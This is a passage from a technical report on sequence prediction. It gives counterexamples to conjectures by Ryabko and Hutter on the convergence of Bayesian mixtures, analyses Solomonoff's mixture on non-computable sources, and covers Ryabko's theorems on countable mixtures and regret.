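Ryabko and Hutter expected the second to hold because a limited KL divergence keeps a predictor from giving probabilities too close to 0. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists the convergence of general mixtures among the field's unsolved problems and refers readers to this work. Ryabko's book repeats the remark about sparse steps and still marks the time-average KL entry as open.

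Both conjectures are false. The counterexamples below are this report's own. They use a case the inference doesn't cover, in which χ gains its weight at a few rare steps where ρ does very badly, but forecasts worse than ρ at nearly all other steps.

**Conjecture 12.** A source emits the letters 0, 1 and 2. At time t it emits a 2 with probability 1/(t+1) and otherwise a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, independently of the past. The predictor ρ gives a 2 probability 0 and the other letters ½ each. The absolute distance between its probabilities and the source's is 2/(t+1), which tends to 0, so ρ predicts the source at every step. Another measure, χ, gives a 2 the correct probability but splits the rest between 0 and 1 in the ratio 1:3.

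The probability that no 2 appears in the first n steps is ½ · ⅔ · … · n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1), so a 2 almost surely appears eventually. The first 2 reduces ρ's weight to 0, and from then on the mixture makes the same forecasts as χ. The absolute distance of these forecasts from the true probabilities is ½ · t/(t+1), so its time average tends to ½.

The example also works if ρ gives a 2 a positive probability, such as exp(−eᵗ) at time t. A 2 at time s then lowers ρ's probability relative to χ's by a factor of about exp(eˢ), while ρ can regain little more than a factor of 2 at each step without a 2. The chance of no 2 from time m to time n is m/(n+1). By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, applied at powers of two, almost surely for all large enough n the latest 2 by time n came after time 2 ln n. The factor is then at least about exp(n²), far more than ρ can regain in n steps, so ρ's weight tends to 0.

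The example also works with a two-letter alphabet if the source uses odd steps for the rare symbol and even steps for the fair coin, with ρ and χ changed to match. The mixture's average error then tends to ¼.

**Conjecture 13.** Let μ be the source and χ the predictor from the block example in the previous section. In block k, the probability of a 1 is pₖ = 1/Jₖ, where Jₖ = 2ᵏ/ln k. Until the first 1 of the block appears, χ understates this probability by a factor of exp(Jₖ).

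Suppose the alphabet also has a letter 2, which μ never emits and to which χ gives probability 0. In block k, ρ gives this letter probability 1 − exp(−δₖ), where δₖ = 3/ln k, and multiplies μ's probabilities for 0 and 1 by exp(−δₖ). The KL divergence of ρ's forecast is exactly δₖ at every step of the block. It tends to 0, though slowly (it is still 0.43 in block 1,000), so ρ predicts μ at every step in KL divergence and therefore also in time average.

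Let S = J₃ + … + Jₖ₋₁. By the start of block k, ln(μ/ρ) has grown to exactly 3S, because 2ʲδⱼ = 3Jⱼ in each earlier block j. Meanwhile, ln(μ/χ) is at most S, since χ loses at most Jⱼ in block j. So χ has given the data at least exp(2S) times as much probability as ρ, and this lead grows further while only 0s appear in the block. The mixture's forecast for a 1 is therefore at most

pₖ · (exp(−Jₖ) + exp(−2S)) ≤ 2pₖ · exp(−Jₖ).

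The inequality holds from block 4 on, because 2S ≥ 2Jₖ₋₁ ≥ Jₖ. Each step until the first 1 then has a KL divergence of about pₖJₖ = 1 or more, as with χ alone.

In block 10, for example, S is about 496. By the start of that block, ρ's cumulative loss is about 1,489 nats and χ's is at most 496, so χ has assigned the data so far at least e⁹⁹² times the probability that ρ has. But χ understates the probability of a 1 by a factor of e⁴⁴⁵, and ρ has far too little weight to correct the mixture's forecast.

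As in the original example, the time average does not tend to 0 because infinitely many blocks contain no 1, so the answer for the open entry in the table is also "no".

### One example against both conjectures

In the block example, the mixture still predicts μ in absolute distance, because both ρ and χ do and its forecast is a weighted average of theirs. In a variant of the three-letter example, the mixture fails by both measures of error. From time 3 on, the source emits a 2 with probability pₜ = 1/(t ln t), and ρ assigns it probability pₜ · exp(−t). As before, ρ divides the remainder equally between 0 and 1, while χ assigns a 2 the right probability and splits the rest 1:3.

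The KL divergence of ρ's forecast is at most pₜ · t = 1/ln t, so ρ again predicts the source at every step. But the sum of the pₜ is infinite, so the symbol 2 almost surely appears infinitely often. A 2 at time s reduces the probability ρ assigns to the sequence by a factor of eˢ. χ loses an average of only 0.144 nats per step from its wrong split, or about 0.86s by time 6s. Up to terms that are small compared with s, χ therefore assigns the sequence a higher probability than ρ does from time s to time 6s, and during that time the mixture's absolute distance is about ½. The time average of this distance is then at least about 0.4 at time 6s. This happens after infinitely many 2s, so the time average does not tend to 0 in absolute distance or, by Pinsker's inequality, in KL divergence.

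Even prediction in KL divergence at every step, the strictest of the six criteria on that side, does not guarantee that the mixture's time average tends to 0 with probability 1. But the failures become rarer with time, and a weaker form of Conjecture 13 is true. If ρ predicts μ in time-average KL divergence, then the mixture's time average tends to 0 in probability. This means the average is probably small at any one late time, even if large values recur forever on a single sequence.

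To prove this, fix a small ε > 0 and a time n, and stop at the last step up to n at which ρ's total divergence is still at most εn. With probability tending to 1, that step is n. The chain-rule identity also holds up to this stopping point, so the mixture's expected total divergence there is at most εn + ln 2. By Markov's inequality, this total exceeds √ε · n with probability at most √ε + (ln 2)/(√ε · n). Since ε was arbitrary, the mixture's average divergence tends to 0 in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, so does its time-average absolute distance. Because that distance never exceeds 2, its expected time average also tends to 0.

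### Total likelihood and single forecasts

All these results arise because the inequality ρ′ ≥ ½ρ sets a lower bound on the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence so far, but not on its forecast of the next symbol. That forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, one with the next symbol and one without. In the all-1s example, the mixture's probability for the sequence is 256.5 times ρ's just before time 65,536 and 1.5 times ρ's just after. Both factors are well above ½, but the mixture's forecast of a 1 at that time is only about 1.5/256.5, or 0.0058.

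A guarantee that depends only on total likelihood still holds after mixing. If ρ dominates μ with coefficients cₙ, then ρ′, the equal mixture of ρ and another measure, dominates μ with coefficients cₙ/2. This adds only ln 2 to bₙ and leaves its rate of growth unchanged. For example, Laplace's rule mixed with any other measure still predicts every binary i.i.d. source in time average, in both KL divergence and absolute distance.

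## Beyond computable sources: Solomonoff's mixture and arbitrary classes

Solomonoff built his mixture ξ for computable sources, and most i.i.d. sources are not computable. A coin's probability p of showing a 1 can be any real number between 0 and 1, but programs can compute only countably many of these numbers, so a coin with any other p is not a component of ξ.

ξ predicts such a coin anyway because it contains Laplace's rule. Laplace's measure is computable, so it has some positive weight w in ξ, and it dominates every i.i.d. binary source μ with coefficients 1/(n+1). Therefore

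ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w/(n+1) · μ(x₁…xₙ),

whether or not p is computable. Ryabko and Hutter's first theorem on dominance then bounds the expected time-average KL divergence by (log₂(1/w) + log₂(n+1))/n bits per symbol. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 0.11 bits at n = 1,000, nearly all of it due to the weight, and 0.00012 bits at n = 1,000,000.

The same argument shows that ξ predicts every stationary source in expected time average, as Ryabko and Hutter point out. Boris Ryabko's 1988 predictor does this and is computable, so ξ's total expected loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. Figures like those above can't be given here, because no predictor has an error bound that shrinks at one rate for all stationary sources.

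Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, goes further and claims that ξ performs better than classical mixtures with a continuous prior, even in non-computable environments. He repeats the claim in a longer version, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007). ξ never does much worse than a computable mixture, because any such mixture is itself a component of ξ with some weight w. The total logarithmic loss of ξ therefore exceeds the mixture's by at most log(1/w) on any data.

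The guarantee is still much stronger for a source inside the mixture. In Hutter's version, a measure has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that measure generates the data, the expected KL divergence summed over the whole future is at most K bits. For a non-computable coin, the bound on the sum grows with log n. By the earlier argument about limiting frequencies, ξ predicts at most countably many coins in total variation. ξ fails completely on the sequence that the opponent from the first section would build against it.

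Solomonoff's mixture ξ is incomputable, and predicting coin flips doesn't require it because Laplace's rule is enough. Ryabko adds that predicting all computable measures is the ultimate goal only for someone who believes that all probabilities in the world are computable.

### Conjecture 14

Ryabko and Hutter conjectured that ξ does better than this outside its class. Their Conjecture 14 states that ξ predicts every i.i.d. source at every step in absolute distance and every stationary source in time-average KL divergence. Their proof sketch relies on Conjectures 12 and 13, which are false, but parts of the result hold without them.

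For i.i.d. sources, the coefficients w/(n+1) decrease polynomially, so the second dominance theorem gives almost sure time-average prediction in both KL divergence and absolute distance. The theorem does not extend this result from the average to each individual forecast.

For stationary sources, the earlier argument with Hellinger distance gives almost sure time-average prediction in absolute distance. It requires only that ln(μ/ξ) grows more slowly than n on the actual data. By the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem, −(1/n) ln μ(x₁…xₙ) almost surely converges to the entropy rate. The 1988 predictor compresses the data to the same rate, and ξ needs only a constant number of bits more than that predictor, so the condition holds. The argument does not settle the KL version. Neither this argument nor the next one is in Ryabko and Hutter's paper.

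Whether ξ predicts i.i.d. sources at every step depends on its weights. The paper's definition of ξ requires only that the weights be positive, and some positive weights make the first part of the conjecture false. Let ξ₀ be any mixture of all computable measures, and let q₁, q₂, … be the fractions between ¼ and ½. Let sₖ be the probability that ξ₀ gives to the set of sequences in which the frequency of 1s tends to qₖ. These sets do not overlap, so the sₖ sum to at most 1. Let νₖ be a coin that gives a 1 with probability qₖ at every time except tₖ, when the probability is ¾. Let ξ be 1% ξ₀ and 99% a mixture of the νₖ with weights proportional to sₖ.

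Suppose the coin with probability qₖ generates the data. The other νⱼ lose their posterior weight because the frequency of 1s does not fit them. The probability ξ₀ gives the data, divided by the probability the coin gives it, converges to a limit whose expectation is at most sₖ, so the limit exceeds 8sₖ with probability at most 1/8. If tₖ is late enough, then with probability above ¾, νₖ has over 90% of the posterior weight by time tₖ. In that case, ξ gives a 1 at time tₖ a probability above 0.67, although the true probability is below ½.

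For this coin it is a single mistake, but its probability varies continuously with p and so stays above ½ for all p in some small interval around qₖ. The fractions qₖ are dense between ¼ and ½, so by the Baire category theorem some values of p lie in infinitely many of these intervals. On a coin with such a p, ξ makes infinitely many such mistakes with probability at least ½.

No program can calculate the sₖ, so these weights are rather artificial. The proof sketch assumes that a program can approximate ξ's probabilities from below, and the example does not settle that case. Even in that case, the sketch does not justify treating the average of ξ's recent forecasts, a smoother predictor, as another component of ξ. A forecast is a ratio of two probabilities, and approximating both from below does not approximate their ratio from below.

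### A countable mixture is enough for any class

ξ can also predict a non-computable coin without Laplace's rule, because it contains every coin with a rational p, and a mixture of those alone would be enough. Suppose p is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The component with q = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.00017 bits per symbol. The mixture's total loss exceeds this component's by at most a constant, so its time-average loss eventually falls to about that level. Fractions closer to p bring the average loss arbitrarily close to 0. A mixture of countably many coins can therefore predict an uncountable class that contains them.

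Ryabko proved that, for any class of sources, if some predictor works for every member, then so does some mixture of countably many members. The theorem covers prediction in total variation and in expected time-average KL divergence. The class need not have parameters or a prior, and the mixture predicts every member, not just almost every member.

The proof is a covering argument. In the total variation case, each member μ has a density with respect to ρ, the limit of the ratio μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ). We call the set of sequences where this density is positive the support of μ, which has probability 1 under μ and positive probability under ρ. We first choose a member μ₁ whose support has nearly the largest probability under ρ, then choose each later member so that its support adds nearly as much new probability as possible. The added pieces do not overlap, so their probabilities tend to 0. If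 some member's support had positive probability under ρ outside the union of the chosen supports, we would have chosen that member at some step. So the union covers every member's support, except for a set of probability 0 under ρ. Any event with positive probability under a member therefore also has positive probability under some chosen μₖ. This makes every member absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture of the μₖ, for any positive weights.

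For KL divergence, the members usually have no density with respect to ρ, so Ryabko selects members separately for each length n. In place of the support, he uses the set of sequences to which μ gives at least 1/n of the probability that ρ gives them. This set has probability at least 1 − 1/n under μ. The k-th choice adds sequences whose total probability under ρ is at most 1/k. Because ρ predicts μ, a set that is likely under μ cannot have an exponentially small probability under ρ, so a subexponential number of choices covers nearly all of it. Ryabko gives the k-th choice a weight proportional to 1/k² and the selection for length n a weight proportional to 1/n². The extra KL divergence due to these weights, like the logarithm of the number of choices, grows more slowly than n, so it vanishes in the time average.

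The choice of weights matters here. In one of Ryabko's examples, the source emits only zeros, while the k-th component emits k zeros and then only ones. After n symbols, the mixture's probability for the data is the total weight of the components with k ≥ n. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², the loss is of order log n, or about 10.7 bits at n = 1,000. If they are 2⁻ᵏ, the loss is n − 1 bits, or 999 at the same n. From the second symbol on, this second mixture gives the next zero probability ½, however many zeros have come before.

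The theorem describes the form a predictor can take if one exists, but not which classes have one. That question has a complete answer only for total variation, where a class has a predictor exactly when countably many of its members come arbitrarily close to all the others in total variation distance. For KL divergence, Ryabko gives a sufficient condition. For each sequence of length n, take the largest probability that any member gives it, and add these up over all sequences of that length. If the sum grows subexponentially in n, a predictor exists. The sum is at most n+1 for coins and 2ⁿ for the class of all deterministic binary sequences, which has no predictor. For stationary sources it is at least 2ⁿ/n, yet they have a predictor, so the condition is not necessary.

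### The cost in finite time

Ryabko's book contains a version for finite times. For any class and any predictor ρ, some mixture of countably many members of the class has a total expected loss that exceeds ρ's by at most 8 log₂ n bits, plus terms of order log log n. This bound holds for every source in the class and every n. At n = 1,000,000 the main term is about 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. The average is small, but the total is several times the expected loss of a good predictor such as Laplace's rule, which is at most 20 bits on a million tosses.

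No constant could replace 8 log₂ n, as the class of all deterministic binary sequences with finitely many 1s shows. Let ρ forecast ½ at every step, so that its loss after n steps is n bits. In any mixture of these sequences, the total weight on those whose last 1 is at time n approaches zero as n grows. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sequences, so on at least one of them the mixture's loss is n bits plus an amount that grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly. Ryabko leaves open the gap between this lower bound and 8 log₂ n.

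The finite-time theorem also covers classes that no predictor can fully learn, such as the class of all deterministic sequences in which the frequency of 1s tends to ⅓. The best predictor for this class treats each symbol as a coin flip with probability ⅓ of a 1, and loses 0.918 bits per symbol. A mixture of countably many of these sequences does equally well, even though each component predicts every symbol with certainty.

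### When the source lies outside the class

All of this assumes that the source belongs to the class. If the source can be anything, we can still treat the members as experts and try to predict as well as the best of them. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best member. For a countable class, a mixture's regret against a member with weight w is at most log(1/w), so its average regret per time step goes to zero.

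For an uncountable class, every Bayesian combination can fail, even with a continuous prior. A construction in Ryabko's book uses the alphabet {0, 1, 2}. Each binary sequence x whose frequency of 1s tends to a fixed p at a certain rate has its own expert. This expert forecasts like a coin with probability p as long as the data follow x, and predicts 2 forever after the first deviation. On x, it loses h(p) bits per symbol, the entropy of the coin. A predictor that mixes the plain coin with a few simple measures loses the same on average, so its regret per symbol vanishes.

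A Bayesian combination of the experts gives the first n symbols of x the coin's probability multiplied by the total prior weight of all experts whose sequences begin with those symbols. About 2 to the power n·h(p) beginnings are typical, so most of them get a prior weight of about 2 to the power −n·h(p). This doubles the loss to 2h(p) bits per symbol. For p = 0.11, the right expert loses 0.5 bits per symbol, while any Bayesian combination loses about 1 bit on most of the sequences, which is no better than giving 0 and 1 equal probability.

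This does not contradict the theorem on countable mixtures, because the sequences x are not members of the class. If one of the experts generated the data, it would soon deviate from its own x and emit only 2s, which are easy to predict.

A more modest goal is for the predictor's time-average loss to tend to 0 whenever that of some member of the class does. If any predictor achieves this for a class, a countable mixture of members does too. Such a mixture exists for the class of all finite-memory sources, but Boris and Daniil Ryabko proved in 2015 that no predictor achieves the goal for the class of all stationary sources.

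The proof in the book constructs, for any sequence x, a stationary measure that predicts it. A hidden chain moves from state j to state j+1 with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. In state j, it emits the j-th symbol of x. The chain returns to state 1 after 1.64 steps on average, so it has a stationary distribution, which gives state 1 probability 0.61. The probability of reaching state n from state 1 without a return is 1/n². The measure therefore gives the first n symbols of x a probability of at least 0.61/n², for a loss of at most 20.7 bits at n = 1,000. No single predictor can succeed on all deterministic sequences, even though each has a stationary measure that predicts it.

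Ryabko advises enlarging the model class until it is certain to contain the source, and letting whatever is unknown about the source be arbitrary. A mixture of the class's members can then achieve the best possible worst-case average loss, but this loss may never reach 0. Suppose a coin's probability changes once every 100 tosses on average, at arbitrary times and to arbitrary values. Ryabko estimates that even a predictor that knows when the changes happen may lose 0.043 bits per symbol forever. The larger class is also harder to specify, and the theorem does not provide a procedure for finding the right mixture.

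Agents whose actions affect the data face two further problems that mixing does not solve. Some actions are traps from which the agent cannot recover, and the agent may have to explore to get the observations it needs.
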